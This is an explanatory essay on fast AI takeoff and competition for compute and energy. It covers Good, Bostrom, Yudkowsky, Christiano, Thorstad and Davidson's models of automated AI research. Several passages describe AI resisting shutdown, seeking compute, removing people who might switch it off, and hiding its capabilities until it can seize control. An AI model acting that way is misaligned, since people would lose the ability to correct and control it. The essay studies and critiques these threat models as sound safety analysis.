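# Fast AI takeoff and the competition for computing power and energy

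## What takeoff means and which resources are at stake

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI about as able as a person to AI far beyond human ability. Most accounts of a rapid takeoff rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. This raises the questions of how fast AI would improve, who would end up with the chips and electricity, and what would remain for people. These questions were almost entirely speculative for decades, but they are now partly empirical because AI systems do some of the work in the firms that build them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) see signs over the past year of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

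### Good's argument and its hidden premise

The idea is nearly as old as the computer. Alan Turing thought in 1951 that once machines could think at all, they would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments). The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in a 1959 IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Once a machine was good enough, he said, people could have it design a better one. Machines would then take over the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Good left open whether the result would be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

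Later writers cite the 1965 version of the argument, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about such an explosion, reproduces the passage in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* up to the claim that this machine is the last invention people need ever make. Good made that claim on the condition, included in a Gizmodo piece on his life, that the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

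Good's word "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine that designs better than people do starts the process, but an explosion follows only if the improver gets better at finding improvements at least as fast as they get harder to find. Good's definition does not guarantee this. Suppose an AI system takes 12 months to double its own research ability and then works twice as fast. If the next doubling takes one and a half times as much work, it arrives after nine months, the one after that in less than seven, and progress accelerates. If the next doubling instead takes three times as much work, it arrives after 18 months and the following one after 27. Progress then slows down, even though AI does all the research and every generation is more capable than the last.

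In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He noted that it might fail, with a 10% gain yielding only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21% above its starting point, however many generations followed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide public, expressed the same issue as a ratio. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", which is how strongly the problem resists effort. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, one assumption his argument needs is that recalcitrance will not grow much on the last stretch to superintelligence.

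There are reasons to doubt that assumption. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, roughly 33 million-fold. Yet exponential growth in hardware has brought only linear gains at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Cunningham and colleagues report that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. This evidence considerably weakens Good's "unquestionably", but it does not refute the argument for AI, because better AI adds to the workforce that improves AI, which better seeds never did for plant science. Whether the added workforce can more than offset the growing difficulty of progress is an empirical question.

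### Two ways to measure speed

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long a system takes to go from roughly human level to strong superintelligence, an intellect vastly greater than that of all humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He chose these classes because they differ in what people have time to do. Over decades, governments can react and engineers can test each somewhat more powerful system before building the next, but a takeoff lasting hours leaves no time for either.

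AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, notes that the criteria for when a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. For example, it is unclear where on the scale to place AI that beats every mathematician but fails at some office chores. The meaning of "fast" has also changed. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* describes a "classic" fast view in which AI goes from automated AI research to "unfathomably superhuman" ability within months, which Bostrom would class as moderate. The wider definition of a fast takeoff, as one that lasts months or less, is more useful because few legislatures can pass a law in that time, and no utility can build a large power station.

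Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to define takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. It is fast if no such four-year doubling comes first. Either would be far faster than current growth. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is growth of just under 3% a year, while doubling in four years requires 19% a year.

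"Slow" in this sense can still feel very sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which AI can perfectly replace human workers and AI output triples every year. With human output held at 100, the figures are as follows.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
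| 2 | 100 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 3 | 100 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 4 | 100 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output first doubles within a single year between years 5 and 6. Over the previous four years it almost doubles, and any ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling. By Christiano's test, the takeoff is therefore slow, even though annual economic growth rises from 2% to 100% in four years. If AI output had grown fivefold a year, the one-year doubling would have begun when AI produced only a third as much as people did. Total output would not have doubled over a four-year period before then, so the takeoff would be fast.

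Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with the idea of a sudden takeoff, thinks economic output is the wrong thing to watch. In his reply to Christiano, he said he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone. If he is right, economic statistics will give no warning. At the other extreme, some people expect no takeoff in Christiano's sense. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of the rival usages, says these people believe AI will never push world growth to something like 30% a year, and adds that such a world could still contain superintelligent computers.

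### How capability can take off while output does not

Both of those positions separate what AI can do from what the economy produces. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* make a similar distinction between how quickly AI improves and how quickly its effect on the world increases.

If a firm's AI system doubled its research ability every month for a year, using the same chips, it would end the year some 4,000 times better at finding new algorithms. On Bostrom's timescale, this may well count as a fast takeoff. Yet builders would finish about as many houses that year as the year before, and farmers would bring in one harvest. As Planned Obsolescence describes the fast view, physical technology hardly improves during the software explosion, and the great change in the material world comes afterwards.

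The gap could also last. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow kind has to improve for AI research to speed itself up. Algorithms are comparatively easy to check, because a programmer can run the new version against the old one. Much other valuable work has no such test, and AI may have little data to learn it from.

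Prices are another reason. Suppose half of all spending goes on things AI can make and half on things it cannot. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, the same money buys about 1.8 times as much of everything, and if AI makes it ten thousand times cheaper, 2.0 times as much. This thousandfold difference in what AI can do barely changes the total, because the part of the economy that AI cannot reach limits it.

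### Compute and what it takes to run it

AI runs on compute, or computing power, which comes from chips and the electricity to run them and is measured in operations. Developers use it to train new models, to test research ideas in trial runs (experimental compute), and to run finished models for customers or for their own research (inference). How much capability a developer gets from its training compute depends on its methods. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving that requirement doubles efficiency. Effective compute is the physical amount of compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

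Suppose a firm needs 1,000 chips for 90 days to train a model. Its researchers then find a method that needs only a third of the compute. The firm can now train an equally capable model in 30 days, or use all 90 days to train one as capable as the old method would have produced with 3,000 chips. If it also buys another 1,000 chips, its effective compute is six times the original, because the new method triples it and the extra chips double it.

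Gains of this size are plausible. The compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, on one simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues use. The multiplication assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale, but they cite evidence that the largest training runs have gained more than small ones.

A better algorithm is information, so a firm can copy it to every machine it owns within minutes. This is why some researchers think a software intelligence explosion is possible, in which years of AI progress happen in months without additional chips. Chips and electricity, however, have to come from factories and power stations. The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, but each chip draws power while it runs and turns nearly all of it into heat. Unless fans, chillers or water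 remove that heat, the chip slows down or fails, and the cooling equipment also needs electricity. Data centers take up land, as do the substations, power lines and generating plants that supply them.

Households have no use for AI training chips, so computation would compete with people mainly for electricity, water and land, and for the labour and capital that could build either a data centre or a block of flats. An intelligence explosion confined to software would not by itself take these resources from people. But more capable AI makes each chip more valuable to its owner, which also raises the value of the electricity needed to run it.

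### Speed, dominance and human welfare

Discussions of takeoff often conflate three claims: that AI capability rises fast, that one actor comes to dominate the rest, and that people lose the use of resources. Each can be true while the other two are false.

In much of his work on takeoff, the economist Robin Hanson has only speed in mind. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* recounts that he argues machine intelligence could make world output double within months, but expects no single project or small group of projects to outstrip everyone else. If ownership of the new economy were also widespread, or if governments taxed it and shared the proceeds, people could have far more electricity and land to use than before.

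A company or state could become dominant even if AI improved at an unremarkable pace, by acquiring most of the world's chips over thirty years through mergers, exclusive contracts and export controls. The dominant party might then leave people poor or supply them generously, two possibilities that Good saw in 1959.

Resources can also shift away from human use gradually and without anyone directing it. Data centres might outbid households and farms for a slightly larger share of power and land each year, for decades, with every sale voluntary and legal. A reader's comment on *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* describes a faster version of this process. In it, competing AI systems respect property and other rights but put everything they have into competition, and each expands until further expansion brings no net gain. The commenter doubts that much would remain for the rest of humanity.

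The claims are connected. Planned Obsolescence argues that if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leading country could probably impose its will on all others, an ability known as a decisive strategic advantage. A six-month lead would matter far less in a thirty-year takeoff. A faster takeoff therefore makes dominance more likely, and dominance makes human welfare depend on the decisions of fewer people. But each step needs its own argument, and evidence for a fast takeoff does not by itself show that people will lack the resources they need.

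There are four competing views of takeoff. Yudkowsky expects that within days or months a single system will outgrow everyone else's ability to control it, and Bostrom expects the same with more reservations. Tom Davidson and others who model the automation of AI research think that automation could compress years of progress into months or less, whether or not a single developer ends up ahead. Hanson and Christiano expect many firms to share in the advance, and weaker AI to transform the economy well before the most powerful systems arrive. Others fear that competition itself could divert electricity, land and materials to computation, because whoever holds back loses ground. This could happen even if it harms people and no one ever wins.

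People who hold these views disagree on five points. The first two are whether automated research would speed itself up, and whether a fixed stock of chips, a shortage of data or the difficulty of coordinating so much research would stop that acceleration. The others are how fast the supply of chips and electricity can grow, whether one system or its owner could come to control most of the world's computing power, and whether ownership, law and politics would keep enough of these resources for human use.

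## The case for one system overtaking the world in days or months

Yudkowsky's version of a fast takeoff is the most extreme of the four views. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes the scenario as its supporters told it a decade or two ago. A small team builds a system that improves itself from "unimpressive" to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, using so little compute that the hardware could fit in a basement. The view took shape in late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, or "foom". Hanson expected many inventors to build on one another's work over decades.

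Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later gave the view its most systematic form. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated it for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). By then the leading systems came from vast training runs, and they put more emphasis on training. They argue that developers grow modern AI by training it, without understanding what goes on inside, so nobody really chooses the goals it ends up with. They think it is easy to predict that people would lose to a superintelligence but hard to predict how, just as a beginner can foresee losing to a chess champion without foreseeing the moves. Their conclusion depends less on an exact speed than Yudkowsky's did in 2008.

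### Bostrom's relation, worked through

Bostrom's relation between effort and recalcitrance can be written as dI/dt = O/R, where I is intelligence. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes O as optimisation power, the amount of design effort weighted by its quality, and R as recalcitrance, the effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence.

While people do the design work, O grows only as fast as the team does. *Superintelligence 6* describes a crossover, after which much of the optimisation power comes from the system itself and O rises with I. On the simplest assumption, a system twice as intelligent does twice as much design work. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, with every doubling taking the same time. Each doubling still gets harder for AI researchers, because each unit of intelligence takes the same effort and each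 doubling therefore takes twice as much work as the last. Only a system twice as able can finish it in the same time.

If the system does all the work after the crossover and its first doubling takes 12 months, the time each later doubling takes depends on what happens to recalcitrance.

| Recalcitrance each time intelligence doubles | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
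|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 6 months | 3 months | 2 years |
| Stays the same | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| Rises by 41% | 17 months | 24 months | 75 years |
| Doubles | 24 months | 48 months | 1,023 years |

Growth speeds up from one doubling to the next only in the top row. But all the times in the table are proportional to the length of the first doubling. If that took a day instead of a year, the 75 years in the third row would become 75 days. So a takeoff can be fast even if AI research keeps getting harder, provided the system is already improving very quickly at the crossover.

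Bostrom's illustration is close to the top row. He assumes that builders working at a constant rate already double the system's capability every 18 months, which means that recalcitrance falls as capability rises. At the crossover, the system adds as much effort as the builders do, and its contribution then grows with its intelligence. According to Thorstad, intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. In practice, some limit outside the equation, such as the supply of chips, would constrain growth before then.

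In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that self-improvement should either slow to a stop or explode. He compared it to reinvesting the interest on a bond, and thought it very unlikely that diminishing returns would be just strong enough to keep progress at a pace familiar to people. One reader objected that the compound-interest equation allows any growth rate, so it doesn't distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one. Yudkowsky replied to a similar complaint that human timescales are a narrow part of the possible range, as livable temperatures are in a universe of stars and near-vacuum.

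The table suggests that the target is not so small, since quite different assumptions about recalcitrance lead to ten years and to 75 years, both human timescales. Another reader pointed out that people will do all the work on AI until it becomes very capable, so its progress starts out at a human pace. Yudkowsky therefore needs to explain why the pace would jump at about the time AI takes over the work.

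### Reasons to expect a jump

One reason comes from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, by Yudkowsky's figure, and their ancestors separated only a few million years ago, yet their abilities differ enormously. In *Hard Takeoff*, he took this as a slight hint that general intelligence has a threshold, where adding the last component makes a mind far more powerful.

Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) offers a guess at the mechanism. Modelling other individuals improved our ancestors' models of themselves, which helped to make language possible. Language brought politics, and politics favoured those who could outwit their rivals. Each improvement made another possible, so progress could speed up without natural selection working any faster. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance fell for a while. Yudkowsky later drew a similar conclusion from the growth of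 the hominid brain. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection enlarges a brain only while the benefit of the extra tissue outweighs the energy it uses. He inferred that the returns to additional brain were increasing, presumably because the wiring had improved.

Bostrom adds that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on a scale that includes other animals. AI might therefore seem dull for years and then quickly pass through the whole range of human intelligence.

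The comparison with apes is weak evidence for a takeoff in days. Yudkowsky himself noted that it is a sample of one, from a process very unlike engineering, and that a few million years allow time for many changes. Much of the gap between people and apes also opened long after modern brains had evolved, as people accumulated knowledge and wrote it down. Still, the comparison makes it plausible that a modest design change can greatly increase ability.

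Digital hardware offers a more direct route to a jump. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor runs billions of cycles. Yudkowsky suspected that the brain's parallelism mostly compensates for its slow neurons, and that a midsize cluster could think much faster than a person while using less total computing power than the brain. A reader called this plainly false and put the brain's power at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second or more. If Yudkowsky is right and a system can think a hundred times faster than a person, it could do a year's thinking in under four days.

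Copying may matter even more. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a researcher, and the next one has to start from the beginning, while every copy of a trained system starts with all of the original's skill. At the crossover, the research workforce might grow from hundreds to hundreds of thousands, if there are chips to run the copies. However, faster thought does not speed up everything. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected that a mind still has to test its hypotheses, and some tests need equipment on the scale of a particle collider.

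The chips needed for a fast takeoff might already exist. A hardware overhang is computing capacity that exists before anyone knows how to use it for thinking. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that hardware was so far ahead of AI theory that getting AI right could cause a huge, sudden jump in capability. If a firm owned 1,000 chips and found an algorithm that ran a human-level mind on ten, it would have a hundred such minds that day. A reader quoted in *Superintelligence 6* replied that this overhang has probably been used up and could only happen once.

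That reply is now strong for training, since developers already train on the largest clusters they can get. But the chips that train a system can also run it. If the same firm needed all 1,000 chips for 90 days to train a system, and two to run each copy, it could start 500 copies on the day training ended. This would give the system a large workforce at the crossover, but it is still a single jump, and it doesn't make the next improvement any easier to find.

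Insights could make improvements easier to find. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* defines an insight as knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. Yudkowsky expected AI progress to jump when systems became able to do AI theory themselves. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. A chain reaction sustains itself only if each fission causes, on average, at least one more. Fermi calculated that the reactor would reach that point between layers 56 and 57. With layer 57 in place and the control rods far enough out, the average was 1.0006 and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 the reaction would have died away.

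As a reader replied, Fermi could use a model to predict which layer would make the difference, but nobody had such a model for AI. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact, because a reactor repeats the same reaction while a programmer or an AI has to find a new improvement each time. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposed to supply the missing model by formalising how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Each side could then state which assumptions it thinks history has ruled out.

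### Whether the growth would last

Chalmers had already restated Good's argument in a way that makes its assumptions clearer. He distinguishes AI at least as intelligent as an average person, AI more intelligent than any person, and AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that the first will probably arrive within centuries and that each of the others will follow within decades of the one before, unless something prevents it. He thinks "within years" would be a reasonable guess for the last step, but his argument does not depend on it, so his conclusion is much weaker than Yudkowsky's.

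Improvement also does not have to continue forever for the argument to work. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases converges on a limit. Chalmers replied that he had specified a minimum size for each step, which rules out such a series. His reply answers the logical objection but does not show whether real systems would keep making steps of that size.

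According to Chalmers, an intelligence explosion needs some capacity that amplifies itself, and programming is a good candidate. Other abilities would improve only as far as they correlate with that capacity. A system could become extraordinarily good at writing software without becoming equally good at war or politics, and world domination would require more than software. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities would rise together to make the explosion important. He thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, since people or the AI systems themselves might decide not to build successors.

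Thorstad objects that rapid growth often stops, and he gives world population as an example. It grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and a famous 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Research also tends to get harder. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending yielded more than forty drugs approved by US regulators, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Thorstad argues that research gets harder because the easy solutions are found first, so replacing human researchers with AI would not prevent it.

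Thorstad finds little in *Superintelligence* to outweigh this. Bostrom's suggestions that developers could improve a brain simulation, give a system more to read or run it on better hardware are plausible, but Thorstad sees no reason to think these improvements would be enough to produce superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough, or that a system might suddenly become able to improve itself through general reasoning. Thorstad thinks these last two suggestions merely restate the hope that an intelligence explosion will happen.

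Bostrom cites Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as evidence for falling recalcitrance. He supposes that capability has doubled every 18 months while effort stayed roughly constant. Thorstad replies that effort grew, since a doubling took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

Thorstad is right about the history, but it weakens Bostrom's argument less than he suggests. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those years, so each doubling took only about 14% more work than the one before. If a system's research ability doubled whenever its transistor count did, it could easily do the extra work, and progress would accelerate. Thorstad's point that better hardware brings only linear gains, as in chess ratings, is a stronger objection. If research ability also grows by equal steps, the work needed, which rises 14% with each doubling, will eventually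 outgrow it.

Even this result depends on the scale. In chess ratings, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one for beginners and champions alike, so equal steps in rating multiply the odds by equal amounts. Chalmers warned that an argument for an explosion can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on its logarithm. *Superintelligence* offers little help in choosing a measure, and *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* considers its thin account of intelligence the book's biggest problem. The relevant quantity is how much more AI research the next system can complete in a month. Thorstad shows that, without measurements of this quantity, Bostrom has not established an explosion. Thorstad's further conclusion that an explosion is improbable depends on treating such growth as extraordinary from the outset.

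### Why almost any goal would call for compute and energy

An AI system that improved very rapidly would not necessarily take anyone's electricity. Bostrom's argument that it would has two parts, both included in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's cognitive abilities do not determine its final goals, so a brilliant system could have a goal that people find pointless or terrible. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different final goals would share many intermediate goals.

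Steve Omohundro made the second argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot cannot win games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. More computing power would let it search more moves, and copies of itself on other machines would protect it against accidents. It has these reasons even if nobody gives it a desire for power. The same reasons apply to a system that proves theorems or, in Bostrom's best-known example, makes paperclips. All of these systems can use more computing power, which requires electricity.

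A limited goal might not remove the incentive. Bostrom imagines a system that has to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be quite certain that it counted correctly, so after finishing it could go on building sensors and computers to check. People use the same land and electricity and might switch the system off, so the system has a reason to remove them.

The weakest step in the argument is from a resource being useful to it being worth the effort and risk of taking it. A system that has to translate a letter by this evening would gain almost nothing from a power station, and trying to take one could get it shut down. The incentive largely disappears if the goal is short-term, if limited resources are enough to meet it fully, or if the system also cares about how it reaches the goal. Defenders of the argument can reply that the most valuable systems will pursue ambitious goals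 over long periods. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers do not know how to train systems to have the limits they want.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that the agent would tend to preserve its desires and favour choices that leave more options for later, but he found no general tendency to acquire resources.

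An agent often has reason to keep its options open. Suppose it must choose between two doors, one leading to a single outcome and the other giving it a choice of nine others. If its favourite is equally likely to be any of the ten, it will choose the second door nine times out of ten. But if a system tries to seize a data centre and fails, people may shut it down, leaving it with no options. Resource-seeking is therefore a much more serious danger in a system strong enough to expect to succeed.

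### From a lead to a decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls that degree of strength a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as a lead sufficient for complete world domination. Whether a head start grows into one depends on how fast the takeoff is. If two projects are six months apart and a takeoff lasts one month, the leader finishes five months before its rival begins and faces no comparable system during that time. If a takeoff lasts ten years, the rival can copy or buy much of what the leader has discovered.

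In Bostrom's account, the leading system first improves its own intelligence. It then hides how capable it is while it gathers money and compute and develops new technology, using skills such as hacking and persuasion. It acts openly only when nobody can stop it. He calls the result a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. If the system obeys its developers, that agency could be a company or a government.

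One counterexample is the United States, which was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to take over the world. Bostrom replies that human governments hold back for reasons an AI system might not share, such as aversion to risk and disagreement among the people who would have to carry out the plan. His reply explains why an AI system might use an overwhelming advantage, but it does not show that intelligence alone would provide one.

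In the argument map, that claim is a separate premise, which states that a superintelligence has both the cognitive and the physical means to take control of any resource on Earth. The physical part is harder to defend. A system might break into a network in minutes, but it would need people or robots to run mines, factories and power stations, and people could cut the power while it still depended on them. Thorstad objects that a list of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, social influence and access to weapons, does not show that an AI system could permanently disempower humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a weaker mind should not expect to foresee a stronger one's methods. That is a fair warning against complacency, but it makes the claim very hard to test before it is too late.

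Chalmers thought that an intelligence explosion might be inevitable if the first AI to surpass people placed great value on creating still more intelligent successors. If other systems of similar ability already existed, they might be able to keep such an AI in check.

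## The case for rapid acceleration through automated AI research

Bostrom and Yudkowsky never measured how much more research a better AI system could do. Since about 2023, a group of researchers has tried to estimate this with the equations economists use to study innovation. The most prolific of them is Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. He and his co-authors expect a slower takeoff than Yudkowsky does, but one still fast enough to fit several years of progress into one. Their argument depends only on ordinary software improvements that each help to produce the next, not on a threshold of general intelligence or a single great insight.

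The approach grew out of attempts to predict when human-level AI would arrive. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 the compute needed to train a system comparable to the human brain, allowed for better algorithms, and got a median date of 2050. Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework kept her method for estimating the compute requirement and added a feedback loop in which AI that automates part of AI research brings the date forward. His model covered spending on chips, hardware research and partial automation. His later work focuses on how software develops once AI can do all of the research.

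In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suppose that a developer has AI able to do every task of its research staff but never gets another chip. They define software as everything except hardware, including training data and the tools that developers build around a model. Software progress would first speed up sharply, because the developer could run far more automated researchers than it ever had human ones. It would then either keep accelerating or slow down as improvements got harder to find. Eth and Davidson warn that if it kept accelerating, rules based on computer hardware would quickly go out of date, since the same chips would run ever more capable systems.

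### The condition for acceleration

Let A be the efficiency of AI software and E the research effort that goes into improving it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of efficiency, which is E<sup>λ</sup>/A<sup>β</sup>. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another. The exponent β measures how quickly the work gets harder. Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate that a given workforce can achieve falls by a factor of 2<sup>β</sup>.

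While people do the research, research effort, E, grows only as fast as firms can hire. If efficiency grows at a steady rate during that time, the extra researchers must be exactly offsetting the extra difficulty, so efficiency doubles λ/β times for each doubling of effort. This ratio is r, the returns to research, and it can therefore be estimated from historical data. If the research workforce doubled every 12 months and efficiency doubled every 10, r would be 1.2.

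Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>. If λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. If r is exactly 1, efficiency keeps growing at the same exponential rate, and if r is below 1, the growth rate gradually falls.

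The same result follows from a single doubling. Suppose there is no penalty for parallel work, so λ is 1 and β is 1/r. If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 0.71 times as long. If r is 1.2, it takes 1.78 times as much work and 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.8, it takes 2.38 times as much work, so even with twice as many researchers it takes 1.19 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup> times as long as the one before.

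A penalty for parallel work leaves the threshold at r = 1 but makes progress speed up or slow down more gently. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months. In its last two columns, doubling the workforce raises the pace of research by only 23%.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last, no penalty | Time for ten doublings | Relative length with a heavy penalty | Time for ten doublings |
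|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months | 0.90 | 39 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 months | 0.97 | 52 months |
| 1 | 1 | 60 months | 1 | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 148 months | 1.05 | 77 months |

The penalty shortens the bottom row because r is fixed. If extra researchers helped little in the past and efficiency still grew as fast as it did, the work must have been getting harder more slowly than if they had helped a lot.

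Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits. Progress accelerates only until then, and that period could be short.

The step from A to E is the weakest part of the derivation. A developer that halves the cost of running a system can run twice as many copies, but halving the cost of training one gives it a more capable system, and treating greater ability as a larger headcount is much harder to justify. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Its own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks.

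This objection counts against forecasts in which a developer runs millions of copies of a mediocre researcher. But Chan and colleagues point out that it also favours an explosion in one way. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, an improvement that turns mediocre systems into brilliant ones is worth more than the standard model implies.

### Simulating a year of automated research

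The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how much progress would fit into a year. Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation starts when a developer can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900. Compute stays constant, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal advice. The outcome depends mainly on three parameters.

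| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial jump in the pace of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial jump is far smaller than 900-fold because the extra researchers share the same chips for their experiments and get in one another's way. In a simple model Davidson and Houlden use as a check, thinking 30 times as fast makes progress 5.5 times faster, while having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 2.8 times faster. Together these give a 15-fold jump. A survey of five AI researchers implied a 10-fold jump when it asked about the total and a 28-fold jump when it asked about each source of speed separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8-fold to be cautious, partly because weaker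 AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements.

Davidson and Houlden estimated the distance to the limits by comparing machine learning with human learning. They supposed that training the first such system takes about 10<sup>28</sup> operations, whereas a human brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> during a lifetime of learning. Closing that gap would make training some 10,000 times more efficient. People also learn inefficiently, since they spend little of their time on relevant material and much of that material is badly explained. Allowing for improvements in both the material and the learning algorithms, Davidson and Houlden put the limit between a million and 10<sup>16</sup> times the starting efficiency. They count each factor of ten as one year because effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software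 improves and reaches zero at the limit.

The simulation also includes a penalty for parallel work. At the penalty's median value, doubling research labour raises the pace by 23%, as in the right-hand columns of the earlier table. The computer then draws thousands of combinations from these ranges and works out what happens in each.

In 57% of the runs, software improvements alone produce at least three years of AI progress within one year, and in 18% they produce at least ten. The same amounts of progress occur within four months in 41% and 12% of the runs. A year of progress here includes gains from both software and compute. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to each, so software has to make six years of its usual gains to produce three years of overall progress. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and about three more passed before OpenAI's reasoning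 model o3.

The probability of making three years of progress in one year depends much more on the initial jump in pace than on any later acceleration. At the median values, the doubling time for software efficiency falls from its recent three months to 11 days after the jump, and each doubling then takes about 97% as long as the last. Even if the pace never rose again, the developer would make eight years of software progress in a year, or four years of overall progress. Making ten years of progress in one year usually requires returns to research to stay high for a long time and the limits to progress to be far away.

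Two variants change the model's structure. In one, developers have to use part of each software improvement to shorten training runs, since they cannot release a new generation every week if each takes three months to train. This hardly changes the results. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before taking it over completely. The chance of ten years of progress in one year then rises to 32%, although Davidson and Houlden think this is because they also used higher values for r and for the distance to the limits.

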